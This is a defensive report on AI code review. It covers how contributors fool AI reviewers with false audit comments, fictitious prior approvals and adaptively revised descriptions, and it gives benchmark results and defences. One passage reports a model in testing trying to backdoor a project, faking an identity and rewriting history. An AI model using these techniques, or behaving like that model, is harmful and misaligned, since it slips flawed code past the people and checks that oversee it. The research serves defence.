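# Layered defences for AI code review: protecting merge and deployment decisions from prompt injection and manipulated verdicts

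## What is an AI code gate, and who might try to fool it?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. On hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab, the author submits the change as a pull request (GitLab calls it a "merge request"), which contains the edited lines, a title and a description. It stays open for comment until someone merges it into the project's main copy. The reviewer used to be a colleague, but increasingly it is an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change, comments on it and gives a verdict for or against. The AI reviewer is one part of the gate, the whole mechanism that decides whether a change goes in. The gate also includes automated tests, rules about whose approval counts, and people who can override the rest.

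The weak point of an AI code gate is that the person seeking approval wrote most of what the model reads, including code comments, variable and file names, commit messages (the short notes attached to each saved step), the description of the change, and replies to questions. A reviewer needs this text because a change is often hard to understand without its stated purpose, but an attacker can use the same text to win approval for a harmful change.

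### How widely projects use AI review

The largest figure comes from GitHub's data on its own product. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. Usage had grown tenfold in about a year.

In a narrower, independent count, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 2.83 million pull requests carrying the signature of an AI coding agent in public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of those the same product appeared as both author and reviewer. The count is a lower bound because it misses reviewers that leave no recognisable signature. Sonar, which sells code-analysis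 tools, reports in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 55% of the 1,149 developers who answered a survey in October 2025 used AI for code review.

Most AI code review is still advisory, but that is changing. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option for administrators to count Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires.

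It is harder to tell how much reviewing people still do alongside the AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of public repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of those requests without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, the rate of comments had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Comments are a crude proxy for attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to add, and the two samples differ. Still, it seems likely that more changes now get some review and that the typical review involves less human scrutiny.

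### One change, from submission to deployment

Suppose an online bookshop keeps its orders in a database, and a contributor opens a pull request to add an order search. The new code pastes whatever a customer types into the search box directly into the text of the database query. This creates a textbook vulnerability called SQL injection: a customer can type a fragment of query language that changes the query and lets them read other people's orders. The safe method passes the search term to the database separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command. Just above the unsafe line, the contributor has added a comment stating that the security team has audited this query. No audit took place, but the comment is an unverifiable claim for a reviewer that can see only the repository.

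Opening the pull request prompts a server to build the project and run its tests before any reviewer, human or AI, has looked at it. Author-controlled text already matters here, because the contributor may have written some of the tests and because the scripts that run them sometimes handle the title or description carelessly. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, describes an attack that the security company Radware uncovered. On 1 September 2026, someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments, each containing a hidden system command, to 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. The command could run only where a project's automation inserted the posted text directly into a script. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases. The attack needed no language model. It exploited the same mistake as the bookshop's query, which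 let submitted text become part of a command.

The AI review comes next. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes in unusual detail the system used by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A small program first sorts each merge request by size and by whether its file paths sound security-related. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer, while a large or sensitive one gets up to seven specialists in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A filter removes files that the company regards as noise. The specialists then send their findings to a coordinator, another language model, which merges duplicates, drops findings it classifies as speculative, and issues a verdict.

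Author-controlled text enters at several of these steps. Cloudflare assembles the coordinator's prompt from the merge request's details, its comments, earlier findings, the paths of the changed files and any project-specific instructions. It strips out the tags that separate parts of the prompt so that an author cannot forge a boundary. Ordinary sentences still get through, as the bookshop's audit claim would. Other products draw on more sources. Copilot follows links to related issues and pull requests, and since June it also takes guidance from the AGENTS.md instruction file at the root of the repository, as GitHub (2026) announced. Anyone who can get an edit to that file merged can influence later reviews.

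A code author usually gets another chance after the verdict. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) describes an option to rerun the review automatically whenever new commits arrive, and Cloudflare's merge requests go through 2.7 reviews on average. Cloudflare's coordinator also reads developers' replies to its findings. If a developer says they won't fix a problem, the system treats the finding as resolved. If they disagree with the finding, the coordinator considers their argument and either accepts it or argues back. This is reasonable in a company that trusts its developers, but it also lets an author try to change the verdict after the reviewer has found the flaw.

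Once the change passes the gate, it joins the main copy, and a release process (automatic in many projects) puts it on the live servers. The comment about the audit goes with it. A year later, that comment will be part of the bookshop's established code, where the next reviewer will have even less reason to doubt it.

### Four ways for the decision to go wrong

Prompt injection is text that redirects a language model away from what its operator wants. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model will read as it works, such as a web page or a source file. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, credits Greshake and colleagues with the foundational account of indirect injection. Thornton classes deceptive code comments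 as indirect because the attacker controls the data but not the reviewer's instructions. Most prompt injection in code review is indirect, though the distinction is less clear when a contributor can reply to the reviewer.

The term covers two failures that call for different remedies. In one, the reviewer obeys an instruction. If the bookshop comment had contained an order to approve the change and the model had complied, the gate would have failed because the model treated data as a command. An agent with tools can do more harm than wrongly approving a change. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text on Microsoft's code-hosting platform that can lead a coding agent to fetch sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

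In the other, the reviewer accepts a false claim as true. The actual bookshop comment contains no instruction. A reviewer that relies on it is still doing its assigned task, but doing it badly because the evidence is bad. Taking away the reviewer's tools would limit the damage from an obeyed instruction but would not prevent this failure, and a filter that searches for commands would miss the comment too. Thornton points out that comments are a legitimate and expected part of the input, and that the model cannot verify them.

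A third failure occurs after the review. The security specialist may spot the unsafe query, but the finding may then be lost, altered or misread before the decision. At Cloudflare, for instance, a single warning in an otherwise clean merge request still leads to approval with comments. If the bookshop flaw is graded as a warning instead of the top severity it deserves, the gate lets the code through even though the reviewer found the problem.

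The reviewer may also never examine the harmful part. Cloudflare's noise filter removes lock files (which record the exact versions of outside packages), bundled copies of other people's code and most files marked as machine-generated. Until August 2026, Copilot did not review very large pull requests or automatically review those opened by bots, according to GitHub (2026). If the unsafe query is in a skipped file, even a skilled and sceptical reviewer will miss it.

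### Who the attacker might be

Attackers differ in what they can write and whether they can test a change on a copy of the gate before submitting it to the real one.

| Attacker | What they control | Can they rehearse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside contributor | Code, title, description, commit messages, comments and replies; no right to merge | Often, if the project is public and its review tool is on sale |
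| Insider | The same text, plus a reputation and perhaps the right to approve changes or edit the reviewer's instructions | Usually, sometimes with the very same reviewer |
| Compromised dependency | Code and comments inside an outside package; not the pull request that brings it in | Against popular review tools, but seldom against one project's gate |
| Compromised coding agent | Whatever its developer can write, with that developer's permissions | Often, as part of its ordinary work |

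In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) rehearsed an attack by an outside contributor. They made private copies of real projects, set up the same kind of AI review as the originals, and submitted changes that brought back known vulnerabilities. After each rejection, a language model revised the description. An attempt cost less than two dollars on average. They consider this kind of access realistic for most open-source projects. This is plausible, since some projects keep the reviewer's prompt in the public repository and anyone can connect a commercial reviewer to a private copy. The real gate then receives a single polished pull request and none of the failed drafts. An adaptive attacker, who revises a submission until it passes, doesn't need a copy if the real gate responds to every new push, but this leaves a record of the failed attempts.

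Thornton assumes a weaker opponent, an insider who can write comments but does not know which model or instructions the reviewer uses. That may be true in some companies, but it would not be at Cloudflare, where staff can run the same agents with the same prompts on their own laptops. This lets engineers fix problems before submitting code, but it also lets a malicious employee test an attack on the same setup beforehand. Insiders also have a level of trust that text alone cannot create. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, in which a trusted maintainer of a widely used compression tool hid malicious code among routine maintenance.

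An attacker who uses a compromised dependency never contacts the bookshop. One of the bookshop's own developers opens the pull request that updates the package, unaware that the package contains poisoned text, so the pull request's description is honest.

Coding agents belong on the list because 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, according to the survey in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). An agent that has read hidden instructions can write the harmful code, the reassuring comment and the replies to the reviewer under a trusted colleague's name. An agent may also be the attacker itself. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that in one test, Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor, then used a fake second identity and rewrote the version history when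 challenged.

### Two kinds of error

A gate makes a false acceptance when it approves a harmful change, and a false rejection when it blocks a sound one. A figure for false acceptances means little without one for false rejections, since a gate that blocks every change never accepts a harmful one.

Before trying any manipulation, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested six models on 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, but also 88% of the fixed ones. In a hand-checked sample, 57.5% of its alerts on fixed files pointed to some other real bug, but a gate that blocked on every such alert would still stop most work.

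In an ordinary company, good changes far outnumber attacks, so even a low false-rejection rate blocks many of them. Cloudflare's system handled 48,095 merge requests in 30 days. At a false-rejection rate of one per cent, it would have wrongly blocked about 480, and engineers who are wrongly blocked too often learn to bypass the gate. Cloudflare says it biases its verdicts towards approval, and a human reviewer can force a merge request through with a comment. Reviewers did so 288 times in those 30 days, in some cases because the block was mistaken and in others because the change was urgent.

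### What counts as a separate layer

Tightening one check to reduce false acceptances tends to increase false rejections, which is a reason to use several different kinds of checks. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* defines it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to "establish variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* is more explicit about how the layers relate, describing them as independent and redundant, with no exclusive reliance on any one of them, however robust.

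Independence is hard to achieve. In its 2022 guide to engineering secure systems, NIST distinguishes redundancy (using several of the same element) from diversity (varying the design). A single cause can make identical elements all fail in the same way, and NIST names diversity as the way to address this.

A workable test for a code gate is whether one thing the attacker writes could defeat both checks. Running the same model three times on the bookshop change and taking a majority vote would guard against random errors, but would do little about the audit comment, because every run reads the comment and is equally likely to be misled by it. Static analysis, which inspects code by fixed rules without running it, has its own blind spots, but it can flag a query built from pasted text whatever the comment next to it claims. A human reviewer is a separate layer if they read the code, but much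 less so if they read the AI's summary and click approve.

Many real designs fall somewhere in between. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers have different instructions and run on several models, but they read a shared background file drawn from the coordinator's prompt, and all their findings pass through the coordinator. Against a false claim in the description, seven such reviewers offer more protection than one, but probably much less than seven independent reviewers would, because their miss rates multiply only if their misses are unrelated.

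## Which claims by an author sway an AI reviewer?

A reviewer can follow a rule never to obey commands in the code it is judging, but there is no equally simple rule for how far to believe a claim such as the bookshop's audit comment. Alexopoulos and colleagues use the term "contextual-bias injection" for skewing a reviewer's judgement with such claims.

A reviewer that ignored everything the author said would review badly. It starts from a diff, the list of changed lines, which by default shows only three unchanged lines on either side of each edit. *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes review comments, therefore gives its model more of the surrounding code, along with the pull request's title and body, which usually explain the purpose and scope of a change. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a test set for reviews of Python projects, includes the description and the linked issue because without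 them a model cannot identify the intent behind a change and its review stays superficial. For example, if the bookshop's contributor deletes a limit on the length of search terms, the deletion looks like a mistake when the description mentions only tidying the page, but deliberate when it mentions customers who cannot search for long titles.

A reviewer that believes the author will also usually be right. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents on how well the description fitted the size and type of the change. Only 406 (1.7%) fell below the threshold for a clear mismatch. The score found just 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher, but still low. This helps an attacker, because taking descriptions at face value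 seldom leads a reviewer to the wrong verdict in ordinary work.

### The same flaw under 15 descriptions

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the description by holding the code fixed. They automatically reversed 150 fixes for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real projects, restoring the original flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a title, description and commit message for each reversed fix in 15 different framings, producing 2,250 pull requests. The framings include claims that an earlier discussion already approved the change or that a new version of an outside package requires it. Others present the change as a bug fix, cite test coverage or an urgent outage, or bury the harmful edit in a long list of clean-ups. After filtering, 1,062 pull requests remained.

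Eight models reviewed these changes as agents. Each could read the diff, browse and search the repository, look at its history, and approve the change. The instructions asked for a review and a decision but didn't mention security, so the results describe routine review. A reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities might do better.

The main measure is the refusal rate, the share of malicious pull requests that the reviewer did not approve. The attack success rate is the remainder, out of all valid runs. Reviews that ended without a decision and refusals over style both count as refusals. The second measure, the security reason rate, is meant to account for this. Another language model judges whether the reviewer's explanation cites a security problem, even if it is the wrong one.

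Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused roughly 70% of the time or more under every framing. Refusal rates across the benchmark averaged about 20 percentage points lower for the other five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast. Weaker models refused less than 35% of the time under the two framings that cited prior approval or an outside package.

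Reviewers caught SQL injection, the bookshop's problem, more reliably than any other kind of flaw. Opus 4.7 had a security reason rate of 94% on it, against 30% for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Part of that gap comes from wording, since reviewers often spotted the memory error but described it as an ordinary bug.

### Claims the reviewer can check, and claims it cannot

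The descriptions that worked best on the weaker models cited something outside the pull request. Those citing prior approval or a package's requirements disclosed that the code would behave differently, but justified this with a reason the reviewer couldn't look up. A false claim about tests is easier to expose because the reviewer can check whether the diff contains them. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected pull requests with such claims because the tests were missing, but approved the same code when the description cited a fictitious earlier review.

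Some claims fall in between, such as a description saying that a deleted check was redundant because the calling code already does the same job. The reviewers had the tools to verify this, but several repeated the explanation and approved the change without looking. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this. Whether a claim can be checked therefore depends partly on how much work the reviewer does and partly on what it can access. Real projects keep records of their issues and reviews, so a gate that could read them could test a claim of prior approval with one lookup.

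The table gives the security reason rates for four of the 15 framings. The "bland" description is a sentence or two of neutral maintenance language.

| Reviewer | Bland | Prior approval | Package compatibility | False test coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.9% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| GLM-5 | 53.4% | 44.6% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
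| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.7% | 19.3% | 27.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.0% | 13.3% | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 26.4% | 13.3% | 24.7% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.2% | 12.1% | 22.0% | 57.1% |
| Grok Code Fast | 16.0% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.4% |

Melo and colleagues define the security reason rate as a share of blocked pull requests, but the published percentages don't fit that definition. They appear to be the share of all pull requests that the model blocked for a security reason. The percentages for Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok Code Fast all correspond to whole numbers out of about 150, the number of pull requests per framing before filtering.

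On that reading, these three models faced the same 150 flaws in every column. Haiku 4.5 blocked 67 of them on security grounds when the description was bland, 29 when it claimed prior approval, and 99 when it claimed test coverage that didn't exist. So a lie that the diff contradicts left the attacker worse off than saying almost nothing. (Talk of tests may also have led the model to think about security.)

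Whether a reviewer can check a claim doesn't fully explain how well the claim works. Melo and colleagues count a fake security analysis among the claims that a reviewer cannot validate, yet Haiku 4.5 blocked 85 of the 150 flaws under the framing that opens with one, more than under the bland description. Dense technical jargon, which cites no outside approval, worked about as well on Haiku 4.5 as the compatibility claim did. Urgency had opposite effects on different models. Grok Code Fast refused only 10% of the pull requests that cited an outage, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned for longer and refused 80%.

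GLM-5 gave the most strikingly inconsistent verdicts. It did worst when descriptions claimed prior approval, and it rejected more than 80% of the changes it had approved under those claims when the same code came with other descriptions. It rejected one diff for "removing critical security features under false pretenses", then approved the identical code as a correct clean-up.

The 80% figure probably overstates the effect of the wording, because each change had up to 14 other descriptions and AI reviewers are inconsistent to begin with. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own AI reviewer twice on the same 44 pull requests, and up to a quarter of the verdicts changed. Some of GLM-5's reversals would presumably have happened anyway, but chance alone would not make its explanations cite the fictitious approval as the reason for accepting the code.

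Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better. GPT-5.5 investigated more, using its tools heavily, and rejected many pull requests because the description didn't match the code. It still approved some that came with a coherent engineering explanation, such as restoring the intended behaviour of a login page. Opus 4.7 used its tools about as often as several of the weaker models, but it explicitly described the justification as fabricated or the pull request as an attempt at manipulation in roughly a quarter of its reviews, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-5.5.

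Both models came out in April 2026 and newer ones have since surpassed them, so today's best reviewers are probably harder to sway with a single description that hasn't been tested on them first. SEVRA-Bench doesn't include adaptive attackers, so its results provide little evidence about descriptions that someone has already tested against the reviewer and revised.

### How the filter and the missing control affect the results

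To save money, Melo and colleagues first ran the full set through two cheap models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept only the pull requests that at least one of them approved. Both models are also among the eight reviewers, so their low refusal rates on the retained set are partly a result of the filtering. If at least one of two models approves each pull request in a set, their refusal rates cannot average more than 50%. The filtering doesn't explain the poor results of Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash or Grok Code Fast, which were not used for it.

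The filter makes the stronger models' scores look worse than they would on the full set, because it removed many easy cases. But it would also hide a weakness that only the stronger models have, because it removed any pull request that both cheap models blocked but a stronger one would have approved.

The filter also makes framings harder to compare, because it kept a different set of flaws for each one. The cheap models presumably approved mostly subtle flaws under a bland description, but also plainer ones under a claim of prior approval. That could be why Opus 4.7 scored higher under prior approval than under the bland description. GLM-5's fall from 53.4% to 44.6% is therefore more worrying than it looks, since it did worse on what was probably an easier set.

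The benchmark also lacks an honest control. Melo and colleagues tested neither a truthful description nor an empty one. The bland framing comes nearest, but it too is the work of an attacker who hopes the change will go unnoticed. SEVRA-Bench can therefore rank false descriptions against each other, but it can't show how much harm any of them does compared with no description at all. (Alexopoulos and colleagues did test deleting the text, on a smaller set of attacks.)

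Finally, every flaw comes from a public fix that the models may have seen in training. Melo and colleagues think reviewers could do worse on flaws that are new to them.

### What happens when someone vouches for the code

Alexopoulos and colleagues included a neutral condition when they tested six models on vulnerable and patched files. In this experiment, Opus 4.5 raised many alerts on patched code. The flaws were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser) and memory errors in C. The task was hard because the median file had 707 lines and the median fix changed only five lines.

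Each model judged all 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file contained a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it didn't. These claims appeared in the task prompt, which warrants more trust than a stranger's pull request. The experiment therefore measures how suggestible the models are, not how well an actual attack would work.

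The strong assertion of safety had the largest effect:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
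| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The columns for patched files help explain GPT-4o-mini's drop from 97.2% to 3.6%. The model flagged almost every file under the neutral prompt, patched or not, and almost none once the prompt vouched for the code. It couldn't tell patched files from unpatched ones under either prompt, so the assurance changed how readily it flagged files, with little loss of skill.

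The two Claude 4.5 models became better at telling vulnerable files from patched ones. The gap between the shares of vulnerable and patched files flagged grew from about 8 percentage points to about 18 for Opus 4.5, and from about 2 to about 21 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Two of the researchers compared the explanation for each correctly flagged file with the actual fix. Under the neutral prompt, between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of explanations named an unrelated problem. When the prompt included assurances about the code, the share of correct explanations rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 correctly explained about 52% of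 the vulnerabilities under the neutral prompt and 55% with the assurances, and Sonnet 4.5 about 41% and 44%. The alerts that these two models lost were therefore mostly ones whose explanations had named an unrelated problem.

Of the 240 alerts on patched files that the researchers checked by hand, 181 (75%) were false alarms, and the rest pointed to other genuine bugs. In 40% of the false alarms the model had overlooked a safety check in the code, and in 39% it had misstated what the code does.

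Four of the six models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) date from 2024 or early 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to any reviewer a project would choose today. The two Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, are also several releases behind. The experiment's method is more useful than its figures, because it shows that a fall in detection can't be interpreted without the alerts on patched files and the reasons behind them.

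### Separating a claim from the check on it

A reviewer that blocks a harmful change for the wrong reason may stop it only once, because the author can fix the problem it named and resubmit with the real flaw intact. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests that each contained a vulnerability. It blocked 24 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. In one case, new code let a user resume a saved session without checking that the session belonged to that user's project. CodeRabbit blocked the change over an unrelated problem with how the program displays secrets.

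Based on their results, Melo and colleagues propose that future AI reviewers separate claim extraction from claim verification. The reviewer would first list what the pull request claims, then test each claim against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the commit history or independent outside evidence. They did not build such a reviewer.

In the bookshop example, the first step would yield at least two claims: that the change adds an order search, and that the security team audited the query. The diff confirms the first. Confirming the second requires a record that the contributor can't edit, such as the security team's own log. If the gate has no access to such a record, the reviewer should judge the query as if the comment weren't there, and doesn't need to prove that the contributor lied.

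The evidence must also come from a source other than the author. Chen and colleagues treat everything in the pull request as untrusted, including its tests, because a test can be based on the same false assumption as the comment beside it.

Their own reviewer, PRGuard, is the closest to a working example, although it extracts possible vulnerabilities rather than the author's claims. Fixed rules collect related code before any model forms a hypothesis. A model then describes the change and proposes specific vulnerabilities, and a separate call to the model tests each one against the repository. PRGuard blocks a pull request only when a vulnerability has a complete chain of evidence. Running on DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 22 of the same 31 pull requests and identified the real flaw in 22, compared with CodeRabbit's 16.

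That advantage comes entirely from 12 cases that an earlier PRGuard run, on a different model, originally found. Each system identified 12 of the other 19. PRGuard also wrongly blocked four or five of 50 sound changes (8 or 10%), depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues also did not vary the descriptions to see whether a persuasive one could mislead PRGuard, and they acknowledge that injected text could still bias its account of the change. The case for checking claims separately therefore rests on how reviewers fail without such checks. None of these studies measured how much protection the checks add against an author determined to deceive the reviewer.

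Checking claims would also turn up many honest mistakes. Among 432 agent-written pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly mismatched the code, Gong and colleagues found that the most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the code didn't contain. They recommend that coding tools check for this automatically before review begins. If 1.7% of Cloudflare's 48,095 monthly merge requests had a clear mismatch, a perfect checker would flag about 820 of them. The right response to most of these would be to ask the author to correct the description and then review the code again.

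## Does removing or distrusting the author's text help?

Checking each claim against independent evidence takes work, and for some claims the gate has no such evidence. The gate can instead warn the reviewer not to trust what the author wrote, or remove some of that text before the review starts. In the bookshop example, the reviewer would see the audit comment with a warning, or only the unsafe query. Either defence can stop a false claim from hiding a flaw, but neither helps the reviewer find a flaw it would have missed without the author's text.

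How much these defences help depends on how much damage the author's text does. Two 2026 experiments on deceptive code comments appear to give conflicting results on this.

### Fixed comments have little effect on average

Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Each had one known flaw and was typically 15 to 60 lines long. Only the comments differed between versions of a program. Every program had five versions: one with no comments, and others with comments that were accurate, neutral, subtly misleading, or designed to suppress an alert, for instance by claiming an earlier security review. The first 30 programs also came with more elaborate deceptions, such as forged sign-offs and false arguments that cited real security standards.

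Eight models reviewed the programs in 14,012 evaluations, including the tests of defences. The table compares results for the programs without comments and with comments designed to suppress an alert. "Newly missed" counts programs that the model caught without comments but missed with them, and "newly caught" counts the reverse.

| Model | Caught, no comments | Caught, deceptive comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
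| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The elaborate deceptions were no more effective. Detection was higher on the 30 programs that carried them, mostly because those programs were easier to begin with.

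The experiment could have missed a small effect. If a model newly missed the flaws in five programs and newly caught none, its detection rate would fall by five points, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The scoring may also have counted a few successful deceptions as detections. Thornton counted a flaw as detected whenever the reply contained a keyword for it, so a reply that mentioned SQL injection only to dismiss it would count. In a hand check of 14 replies to the elaborate comments, one merely echoed the comment.

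The "newly missed" column matters more to an attacker than the averages. Llama missed 12 programs that it had caught before. It also caught 11 that it had missed, but those don't matter to an attacker who needs only one harmful change approved. Some of these reversals are chance, since Thornton ran each combination once, but an attacker who can test comments beforehand can keep the ones that work.

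### Comments that the attacker revises

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested that kind of attacker in *ALIBI*. They had a model write new C and C++ functions containing a null-pointer bug, in which a program follows a memory address that may be empty and usually crashes if it is. In their attack, a model uses the detector's explanations to write false safety claims in comments and then to revise them.

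The targets were four research systems that read a function and judge whether it is vulnerable. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained for the task. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and compares the code with past vulnerabilities retrieved from a database. VulTrial has several GPT-4o agents argue the case as in a courtroom.

The benchmark contained 125 bugs. Wu and Nita-Rotaru define the attack success rate as the share of bugs caught before the attack that at least one of the attacker's comments caused the detector to miss. The rate was 97.4% for OpenVul (112 of 115), 91.2% for VulnLLM-R (103 of 113), 95.5% for Vul-RAG (106 of 111) and 100% for VulTrial (105 of 105).

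Thornton's comments were fixed in advance, while ALIBI's were tailored to each detector's reasoning, which helps explain why their figures seem incompatible. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried a single fixed comment asserting that the pointer was safe, it succeeded on 2.6% to 17.3% of the bugs, depending on the detector. The tailored comments succeeded on 43.2% to 100% before any revision, though with ten different comments for each bug instead of one. Revision made the most difference for Vul-RAG, raising the rate from 43.2% to 95.5%. Thornton's results look similar to those for the single fixed comment when counted the same way, as newly missed programs divided by those caught without comments. That rate is between 1% and 7% for the five commercial models and between 14% and 23% for the three open ones.

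Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar contrast in their rehearsed attacks, which covered 33 vulnerabilities from 20 real projects. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) reviewed 17 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit reviewed 16. Across 264 pull requests with fixed templates claiming authority or correctness, a template did better than a plain description only once, and the reviewer rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. When a model wrote arguments specific to the code, 15 of the 33 changes won approval at the first attempt, and 32 had won it after up to ten revisions in response to the reviewer's objections.

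Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. Alexopoulos and colleagues also generated ten new pull requests for each of the 17 changes that needed revision, without showing the attacker any feedback. At least one of the ten was approved for only seven of the 17 changes.

The strength of the model matters too. ALIBI's detectors run on small models or on ones from 2024. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried ALIBI's comment attack on reviewers using Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and it succeeded in 2 of 159 cases (1.3%) against each. But a weak model isn't necessarily easy to fool with a fixed comment. Thornton's open models missed far more flaws overall, yet they showed no significant net effect either.

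The tasks also differed. Thornton's programs are short and self-contained, so the model can usually see the flaw whatever the comment claims. But whether a pointer can be null often depends on code in another file, and a model that can't see that code may rely on a false comment instead. Thornton also asked explicitly for vulnerabilities. The instructions in the framing experiment by Melo and colleagues didn't mention security, and there fixed descriptions did sway the weaker models.

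### Warning the reviewer

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the reviewer's prompt. Thornton tried telling models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code. Across the five commercial models, deceptive comments caused 14 new misses under the ordinary prompt but only four under this sceptical one. They caused ten under a third prompt, which made the model trace data step by step from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Thornton's explanation is that a fixed method left the models less able to notice unexpected problems, such as timing errors.

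*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, reports a similar result for GitHub Copilot. Deceptive pull requests succeeded in 35% of cases, and telling Copilot to ignore the accompanying text and analyse only the diff restored detection in all of them.

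In both tests the attacker could not respond to the warning. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let their attacker revise its comments against the defence for up to five rounds. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate when they replayed the initial comments, written against the undefended detector. The second is the rate after the revisions.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
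| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% / 97.4% | 62.8% / 91.2% | 43.2% / 95.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Warning that comments are untrusted | 67.0% / 93.9% | 70.8% / 93.8% | 17.1% / 42.3% | 86.7% / 99.0% |
| Warning, plus a code-only verdict first | 51.3% / 91.3% | 65.5% / 92.9% | 24.3% / 48.6% | 90.5% / 100% |
| Separate code-only analysis | 18.3% / 49.6% | 0% / 0% | 35.1% / 49.5% | 60.0% / 96.2% |
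| Filtering of unverifiable comments (replay only) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

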